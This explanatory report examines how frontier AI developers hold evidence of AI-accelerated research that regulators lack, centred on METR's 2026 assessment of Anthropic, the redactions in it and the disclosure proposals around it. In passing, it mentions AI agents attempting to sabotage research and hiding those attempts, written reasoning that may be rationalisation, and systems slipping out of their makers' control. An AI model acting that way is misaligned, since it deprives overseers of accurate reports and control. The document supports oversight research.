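# The split between those who hold evidence of AI acceleration and those with authority to act on it

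## What is the mismatch between evidence and authority?

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and now use those models for much of the work of building the next ones. The companies can study whether this makes AI progress faster, and by how much, in their own records, including test scores of unreleased models, logs of the tasks that staff give to AI agents, and spending on experiments. The people best placed to notice a dangerous acceleration therefore work for firms that profit from speed. Governments can restrain these firms by law, but they learn about these matters mostly from what the firms publish or let outsiders see.

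Suppose a developer's internal tests show that its models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, but it has not released the models behind the change. An official with the authority to intervene can see only the products on sale, the company's published scores and its executives' interviews, none of which need look unusual. Something close to this happened in 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated roughly such a doubling at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better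 AI systems) that someone looking only at released models could still have described the pace as unchanged apart from one jump, but that the internal models rule out that description.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. It ranges from an engineer saving an hour with a coding assistant to AI systems choosing the questions, running the experiments and training their own successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and does not sharply distinguish software that helps a researcher from software that replaces one.

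Acceleration evidence is information that bears on whether, and how much, AI is speeding up AI progress. AI can automate much of the work without speeding up progress much. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research team's time and AI reduces that time to zero. The team now works twice as fast, but further improvements in coding will not help it, because the other half of the work still goes at human speed. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule in computer science about bottlenecks. A company that reports how much of its code AI writes therefore tells the public more about automation than about acceleration.

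An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI-driven AI research makes progress accelerate sharply and reinforce itself. The phrase dates to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good used it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. This might compress years of advances into months. Specialists disagree about whether it will happen. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe reached no consensus even on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off, though they broadly agreed that the explosive scenarios are possible and worth preparing for.

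### Why late information costs more when progress speeds up

A developer's own researchers often use a new model for AI research before the public can buy it, a practice known as internal deployment. Early signs of acceleration therefore appear inside the company, some time before the consequences reach everyone else. Those consequences could include cheaper cyberattacks, or systems that their makers no longer understand well enough to control. An authority that wants to prevent harm must find out, decide and act in the interval.

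Chan and colleagues offer a deliberately simple model from which one can work out how fast the interval might shrink. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. The model has software quality growing as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, each improvement brings the next one sooner.

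Averaging published estimates for three subfields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The next three doublings would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth about two weeks. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what used to take a year would take about five weeks.

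In this sequence, a regulator who receives each company report three months late is about two-thirds of a doubling behind at the start. Fourteen months later, under the same reporting rules, the three-month delay leaves him between three and four doublings behind, which is roughly a tenfold difference in software quality.

The assumptions and estimates behind this arithmetic are weak. It assumes full automation, which no company has reached, and leaves out limits on computing power and data. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the ratio of λ to β exceeds 1, and for two of the three subfields the 90% range of estimates extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more hardware. Chan and colleagues also list considerations that point toward faster progress, such as the omission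 of improvements that developers make to an AI model after its main training run. The calculation deserves little weight as a forecast, but it shows how a fixed delay can become a growing one.

A weaker version of the point holds even without an intelligence explosion. If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, as much will change in the two years it takes to write a rule as used to change in four.

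Governments might have longer, because AI systems that excel at AI research may still be poor at biology, manufacturing or persuasion until somebody gathers the data and runs the slow experiments that those fields require. Toner and colleagues note that this lag between automation inside the companies and effects outside them could leave time for policy. But an authority can use the lag only if it knows the lag has begun, and the evidence is hardest to interpret when it would be most useful. The workshop participants who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could each explain away evidence that seemed to count against them. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the resulting dilemma. Rules written early must rest on projections, while waiting for firm evidence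 may leave too little time for measures that are slow to build. Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, a plan that depends on the evidence arriving.

### Why the gap does not close by itself

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something that matters to another, who cannot easily find it out. In AI, the asymmetry comes partly from where the work happens. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research takes place inside the leading companies. Toner and colleagues add that companies often have little incentive to spend resources collecting the relevant figures. Some of the information officials want may therefore not exist in usable form.

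A developer that found its research accelerating dangerously would have a conflict of interest, because it would be weighing public safety against its own competitive position. This conflict can distort a company's claims in either direction. A company has reason to understate the speed of its research if it fears regulation, and to overstate it if it is courting investors. An official cannot simply correct for the bias, since he may not know which motive was stronger when the company made its claims.

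Self-reporting is oversight that relies on information the overseen company selects and supplies. It is cheap and draws on the people who understand the systems best, but it can mislead without anyone lying, because the company chooses what to measure, how to word the survey and which comparison to publish. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in part that the company's survey of how staff used its model gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Readers with only the published report would have found such weaknesses harder to weigh.

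Under delegation, a public authority transfers checking or approval work to the company it oversees or to a private body. Governments have a good reason to do this, since the expertise is already there and would be expensive to duplicate. Aviation regulators let Boeing check its own aircraft, and bank supervisors relied on banks' own risk models. But the authority risks losing the ability to tell good checking from bad, because skills tend to decay when nobody uses them.

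Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator gradually comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Bribery is a crude form of it, but more often an agency recruits from the industry, depends on it for data, hears from it every week but rarely from the public, and comes to see problems as the industry does. Capture and delegation can occur separately, since a captured agency may do all its own inspections but do them badly, and an agency that delegates a great deal may still discipline the companies it relies on.

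### Ignorance, incapacity and choice

An authority may fail to act on a danger because it does not know about it. It may also know but lack the skill to interpret the evidence or the legal means to respond, or it may know, have the means, and choose not to act. These failures call for different remedies, but they look much alike from outside because in each case nothing happens.

When authorities fail to act because they lack evidence, the remedies are disclosure rules, whistleblower protection, or assessors with access to the company's systems. When they lack the capacity to act, they need staff, money and statutes. An agency with three engineers could receive a developer's complete internal test results and be unable to tell whether they showed an acceleration or a change in the tests. Even if it reached the right conclusion, the law might let it regulate only products on sale, when the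 model in question was running solely inside the company. If authorities choose not to act, better information and more staff do little to help. The remedy then is to influence the decision through elections, courts or legislatures, or to give it to someone else.

Choosing not to act is sometimes right. Delay can mean that medicines arrive later or that a rival state gains ground, and powers to slow AI research can be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. When a well-informed and well-equipped authority chooses not to act, anyone who calls that a failure has to argue that the decision was wrong on its merits. Inaction by an authority that never had the facts is a failure regardless, because the authority exercised no judgement.

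In a related scheme, Egan and colleagues propose that the US government build situational awareness (the ability to detect and understand emerging risks), policy agility (the ability to change rules quickly) and incident response (the ability to contain damage). Situational awareness addresses ignorance, and the other two address different kinds of incapacity. The scheme sets out what a willing government would need, so it does not address inaction by choice.

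In practice the categories overlap. An official who would rather not intervene has a motive not to ask for evidence, and his choice then looks like ignorance. Gaps in the law also produce ignorance. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either cover internal research uses inadequately or fail to specify what companies must report. When progress is fast, ignorance can become incapacity within months, because an authority that learns the facts late may find that no measure can take effect in time. In any particular case, it helps to ask whether the authority used its existing powers to demand information, and whether earlier evidence would plausibly have changed its decision.

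### Where the premise may be wrong

Developers sometimes warn policymakers, and governments do not always act on warnings, so companies' silence may not fully explain the mismatch. The paper by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urges policymakers to obtain more visibility into the work those companies do. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

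Outsiders also have some evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It tentatively attributed the change to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so its result leaves open how much AI itself contributed. The companies have better evidence, but they do not have a settled answer either. McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

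How much the mismatch matters depends on why an authority isn't acting. An official who dismisses a chief executive's warning as marketing might reconsider if he could check it against the company's test scores. But if he dismisses it because he thinks winning a race with China matters more than the risk, the same scores could persuade him to go faster.

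## What evidence of acceleration exists, and how much of it is visible from outside?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) gives a detailed inventory of acceleration evidence, proposing 14 metrics and suggesting who should collect them. The paper is separate from Chan and Winter's work on intelligence explosions.

Companies would track how fast AI is taking over safety research compared with capabilities research, how well humans still oversee the work, and how far automation has gone. Governments would set up channels for confidential reporting, possibly of industry-wide totals. The best candidates for those reports are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. Third parties such as nonprofits would make rough estimates of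 headcount and computing use from public sources. They would also design surveys and time-tracking software, but companies would have to adopt these tools and take the measurements themselves.

### Model scores and training efficiency

A developer tests each new model on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmarks most relevant to acceleration use tasks that resemble AI research work, such as repairing software, running machine learning experiments or replicating published papers. By testing unreleased models, the developer can see early what work AI could take over, often before its staff have changed how they work. High scores can mislead because test questions leak into training data, the software wrapped around a model affects its results, and a benchmark can't measure further improvement once models solve nearly all of it. Existing benchmarks also cover mostly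 engineering. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of none for proposing research ideas or setting research direction, and they warned that evidence on such skills might arrive only shortly before full automation.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed score. If this year's methods reach last year's score with half the computing, efficiency has doubled. Companies hold the best data, because an accurate measurement can require training extra models just for the comparison. The measure is meant to separate better ideas from bigger budgets, but some ideas help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the network design behind current language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in a small training run and by a factor of 26 in a run 30 times larger. A company could therefore record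 a jump in efficiency just by enlarging its training runs, without any new ideas.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a related series of figures. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or fragments of words), it is

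L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i)

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perfect predictor would score zero. The test text is a snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began solving long-standing open mathematics problems about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, these models were on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens.

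Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the log-perplexity scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little. Improvement resumes with GPT-5.3 and continues into an unreleased model. The evidence from outside shows a different pattern, as the measures that Epoch AI examined sped up with the reasoning models of 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's flat stretch. Both can be right, because log-perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, whereas reasoning ability owes much to later training. Two regulators who each had only one of these series would date the acceleration at least a year apart.

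The series has other weaknesses. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The figures are decent evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up but weak evidence that AI caused it.

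### Computing power and the share of work done by AI

An AI developer divides its computing power among training runs, experiments, AI agents working for its own staff, and products for customers. If the share going to agents grows faster than the share going to customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Companies keep careful records of this split for budgeting. Outsiders can estimate it broadly from spending, but in 2024 many developers stopped disclosing even the computing power used for pretraining. The split can also shift for unrelated reasons, such as a surge of new customers that raises the share going to products while research is unchanged.

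Capital share, a related figure, is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing. A developer that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 80%. If computing prices rise by half, its capital share rises to 86%, even though the same people are doing the same work.

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development offers more direct evidence. It reports that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervise the work at this level of automation, which the company labels AL4. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to do the rating, so Claude models in effect judged Claude's contribution. A lenient rater would inflate the share, and a change of rater between the two dates could produce part of the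 growth. The direction of the trend is still easier to believe than either number, because it would take a large change in the rating to turn 1% into 26%.

Like the share of code that AI writes, this index measures automation rather than the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human bottleneck, such as choosing the overall direction of research, might speed up progress dramatically but barely change such a measure.

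On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That is consistent with the word "intern", but it doesn't show how much researcher time the system saves. OpenAI's claim is about what the system can do rather than how much of the company's research it does. A system that qualifies as an intern might do 5% of a company's research or 50%, so no one can rank the two companies from these announcements.

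### Trials, surveys and logs

The cleanest way to learn whether AI speeds up researchers is to give AI tools to a randomly chosen group of them and compare their results with everyone else's. Chan and colleagues would add a group in which AI works alone, to test whether the human still contributes anything. Outsiders can run such trials on released models, but only a developer can run them on unreleased ones. Skilled participants are expensive, and the result depends heavily on which people and tasks the organisers choose. One trial that Toner and colleagues cite found that AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down, but it tested tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Trials also take long enough that the developer may have moved to a better model before the results are in.

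Surveys are faster but much less reliable. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reported that by October, informal polls on the company's Slack put the gain from its most capable internal model at about twelvefold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

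The twelvefold figure is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled. If staff work twelve times as fast on 52% of what limits progress, and the other 48%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before, the whole process runs only 1.9 times as fast. Surveys can also understate the speedup, because once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers.

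Records of people's and agents' activity avoid some of these problems. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies the activity on researchers' screens. A shift from writing code to checking AI's code would be strong evidence of automation, though such monitoring raises privacy concerns. Agents leave logs of their work and often of their reasoning, which makes them easier to audit than people. A developer could use these logs to work out how long agents run without human steering, how often anyone reviews the results, and how many defects get through. Few outsiders see the logs, since they can expose a company's methods.

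Logs also need interpretation. An agent that works unsupervised for a day may be highly capable, or its supervisor may have stopped checking its work. The reasoning a model writes down can be a rationalisation. Counts of attempted sabotage leave out any attempts the agents hid successfully.

### What outsiders can measure on released models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so that old and new models sit on a common scale. Epoch AI describes how it built a similar index for mathematics. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

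P = σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together lets an easy old test and a hard new one contribute to the same scale, provided the models that took them overlap enough.

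METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. On this measure and a second one, Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. A maths index showed the same pattern. A fourth index, built from machine learning problems that allow a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress in judging which experiments are worth running may have been slower.

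These tests are also reaching the limits of what they can measure. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page in its model database, lists best scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, and 100% on the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Those scores leave little or no room for a better model to score higher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR then had. By November, METR had put the problem in the title of a post on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which continues "and are getting harder to measure".

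New tests can fix saturation, but public charts will still omit unreleased models. At the time of METR's November report, Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October. Toner and colleagues expect companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer if automated research becomes important to their competitive advantage. The public record would then fall further behind as progress sped up.

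### A model held back for six months

Suppose a lab's best model has been gaining 15 points a year on an index like the ECI, and the pace then doubles to 30. The lab uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. When the pace doubles, its best internal model scores 150. The table assumes a steady stream of models and perfect measurement.

| Months after the change | Best internal model | Best public model | Public gain over the past year |
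|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 142.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 165 | 150 | 15 |
| 12 | 180 | 165 | 22.5 |
| 18 | 195 | 180 | 30 |

For the first six months, every release falls exactly on the old trend line. An analyst who looks at the past year's releases sees the full doubling only after 18 months, by which time the lab has gained 45 points. Real releases are irregular, so the analyst would probably wait even longer before concluding that the trend had changed.

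The result is worse if the lab changes how long it holds models back. Suppose it gradually lengthens the delay from six months to twelve between month 6 and month 18. The best public score then rises from 150 to 165 over that year, which matches the old pace, so outsiders see an unbroken trend even though the lab is progressing twice as fast. Shortening the delay can cause the opposite error. If a lab still progressing at the old pace eliminated a six-month delay over one year, its best public score would rise by 22.5 points, and it would appear to be progressing 50% faster.

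The discrepancy was smaller for Anthropic. According to Infobae, the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. A reader of the earlier document would have had a roughly accurate figure, but would have been relying on Anthropic's own disclosure.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores for internally deployed models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Sensitive details would go to auditors and regulators, and the public would get summaries. In the example, quarterly scores would cut the delay from six months to at most three. But the proposal relies on benchmarks such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the most capable models may already score close to the maximum on both.

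## What did outside assessors find when Anthropic opened its data?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR published its findings on 5 November. The team was small for a question of this size. It amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so the project took roughly half a year of one person's work. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for running its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

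### What METR could examine

METR saw most of the kinds of evidence that outsiders normally lack. Its summary of the data, which Mowshowitz reproduces, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, counts of code changes, and surveys in which each team estimated how much AI helped. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and held about 15 interviews. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. They met the assessors often, collected data for them and commented on the analysis. METR could hardly have made sense of the records in eleven weeks without this help, but it also meant that METR learned how to interpret them partly from Anthropic's own staff.

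The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could question how Anthropic interpreted its test scores but not rerun the tests.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could then disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

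### How the doubling is calculated

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true multiple could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3. METR based this judgement on everything its team saw. The main public support for it is a calculation from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

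The calculation compares two slopes. METR placed each model's score on a timeline and measured how many points a year Anthropic gained before and after October 2025. If g₁ is the earlier rate and g₂ the later one, the acceleration is

r = g₂ / g₁

METR estimates r, the ratio of the recent speed of improvement on a set of tests to the earlier speed, at 1.9. At the new rate, a year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. Because the ratio compares speeds, it does not mean that the models are twice as good. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that it also does not give the time each team saves or the date of the next release.

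The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, it accounts for uncertainty about each model's score but not for the choice of models. It also does not account for the choice of scale. Ability has no natural unit, so the number of points between two models depends partly on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

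In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis still gave a figure around two. The doubling therefore does not depend on one odd choice in the analysis. But the test scores alone do not rule out a ratio of 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration.

### A steeper line or a low starting point

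Slow progress before October 2025 would raise the ratio just as fast progress afterwards would. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may exaggerate their progress and 1.4 may be too low.

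Even a small error in the earlier scores would matter. On the figures above, Anthropic gained about 24 points in the 19 months to October 2025 and 29 in the next 12. If its October 2025 models were really 3 points better than their scores, the gains would be 27 and 26 points, and the ratio of the monthly rates would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

A single jump could also inflate the later slope. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord put the remaining acceleration at about 1.4 after allowing for such a gain. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Anthropic's scores kept climbing quickly after Mythos with its newer unreleased models, which is evidence against a jump being the whole explanation.

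The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders who doubt the slope cannot weigh that evidence, but they can check part of the comparison with other developers against public scores. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result and ended up convinced.

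### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. These judgements are in slight tension. If AI contributes much more now than it did then, the overall pace should have kept rising, unless the other factors faded at about the same time. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, so the slope may still be steepening, but one year of scores is too short a period to show it. According to Rodriguez's account of METR's reasoning, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started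 the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a cause that could have lasted. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may have gained later from the same change in training methods. This would also help explain METR's figure of 1.4, since a baseline that includes every developer would already include OpenAI's faster period.

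The public evidence does not refute this. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, but reasoning training arrived at about the same time, so timing alone cannot separate their effects. A second large acceleration at either company would be much harder to explain by reasoning training alone.

The interviews offer some support for METR's view. One researcher told the team that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on AI's share.

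The staff polls deserve less weight because people judged their own productivity and answered by adding emoji reactions to a Slack message. They rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. Staff may have applied the same loose standard in each poll, so the upward trend could be real even if the figure itself is inaccurate.

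Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to value its AI tools as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI help. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely.

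### Bottlenecks, and tasks that are hard to grade

Faster research need not lead to still faster research if something else runs short, so I. J. Good's feedback loop may depend on whether such limits exist. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, computing power for training and experiments, and data. It found no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its final view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot see which limit METR thought was closest.

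AECI is also built around tasks whose results are easy to verify, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. METR may instead have underestimated it, because growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in test scores has not sped up much even as AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

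METR attributes the twofold estimate to most of the staff on the project and reports considerable disagreement within the team. The team had begun with reasons to doubt that it would find much acceleration. Research tends to yield diminishing returns, and past progress had depended on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require some other input to grow unusually fast. A result that goes against the team's expectations is somewhat easier to trust, but the flaws in the index remain.

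### Three accounts of the same summer

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its own models. In the February 2026 report, it said there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests, which indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in key fields.

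METR found that Anthropic counted one missing survey answer as negative. More seriously, it thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

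By August, the main issue was a large acceleration without full automation. Anthropic's second risk report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In it, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because the best task-based tests could no longer measure improvement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems.

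In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

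Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, and the company had some reason to think that estimate was too high. But readers could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.3 or 1.97. Anthropic also left out its view that the figure might already be above two. These omissions matter because Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions at a factor of two.

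### The factor-of-two threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties safety measures to what the company's models can do. One threshold is reached when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to have security that can keep the world's best-resourced hackers from stealing its models, and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

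In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the acceleration assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

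A sharp threshold of two is hard to apply to a quantity that METR can place only between about 1.3 and 3. Anthropic and METR could also agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the precautions were due, because the threshold can be read in two ways. If it concerns the total pace of progress, METR's central estimate for October puts Anthropic at the threshold. If it concerns only the part of the speedup that AI causes, the 80% guess gives about 1.8, slightly below the threshold.

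The policy also did not guarantee that an outsider would check the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so, Mowshowitz notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's review came from the separate assessment that Anthropic had agreed to.

On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Rodriguez then reported that Anthropic declares the threshold crossed in its latest filing for its planned stock market listing, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. The company now accepts a conclusion that its August report gave the public little reason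 to draw, so attention can move to whether the promised security and monitoring are in place.

### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish gave a fuller defence in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speedup could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

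METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen it were unsure how to combine it. Members of the public can't try to combine it themselves or compare it with what they know from elsewhere, so they must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

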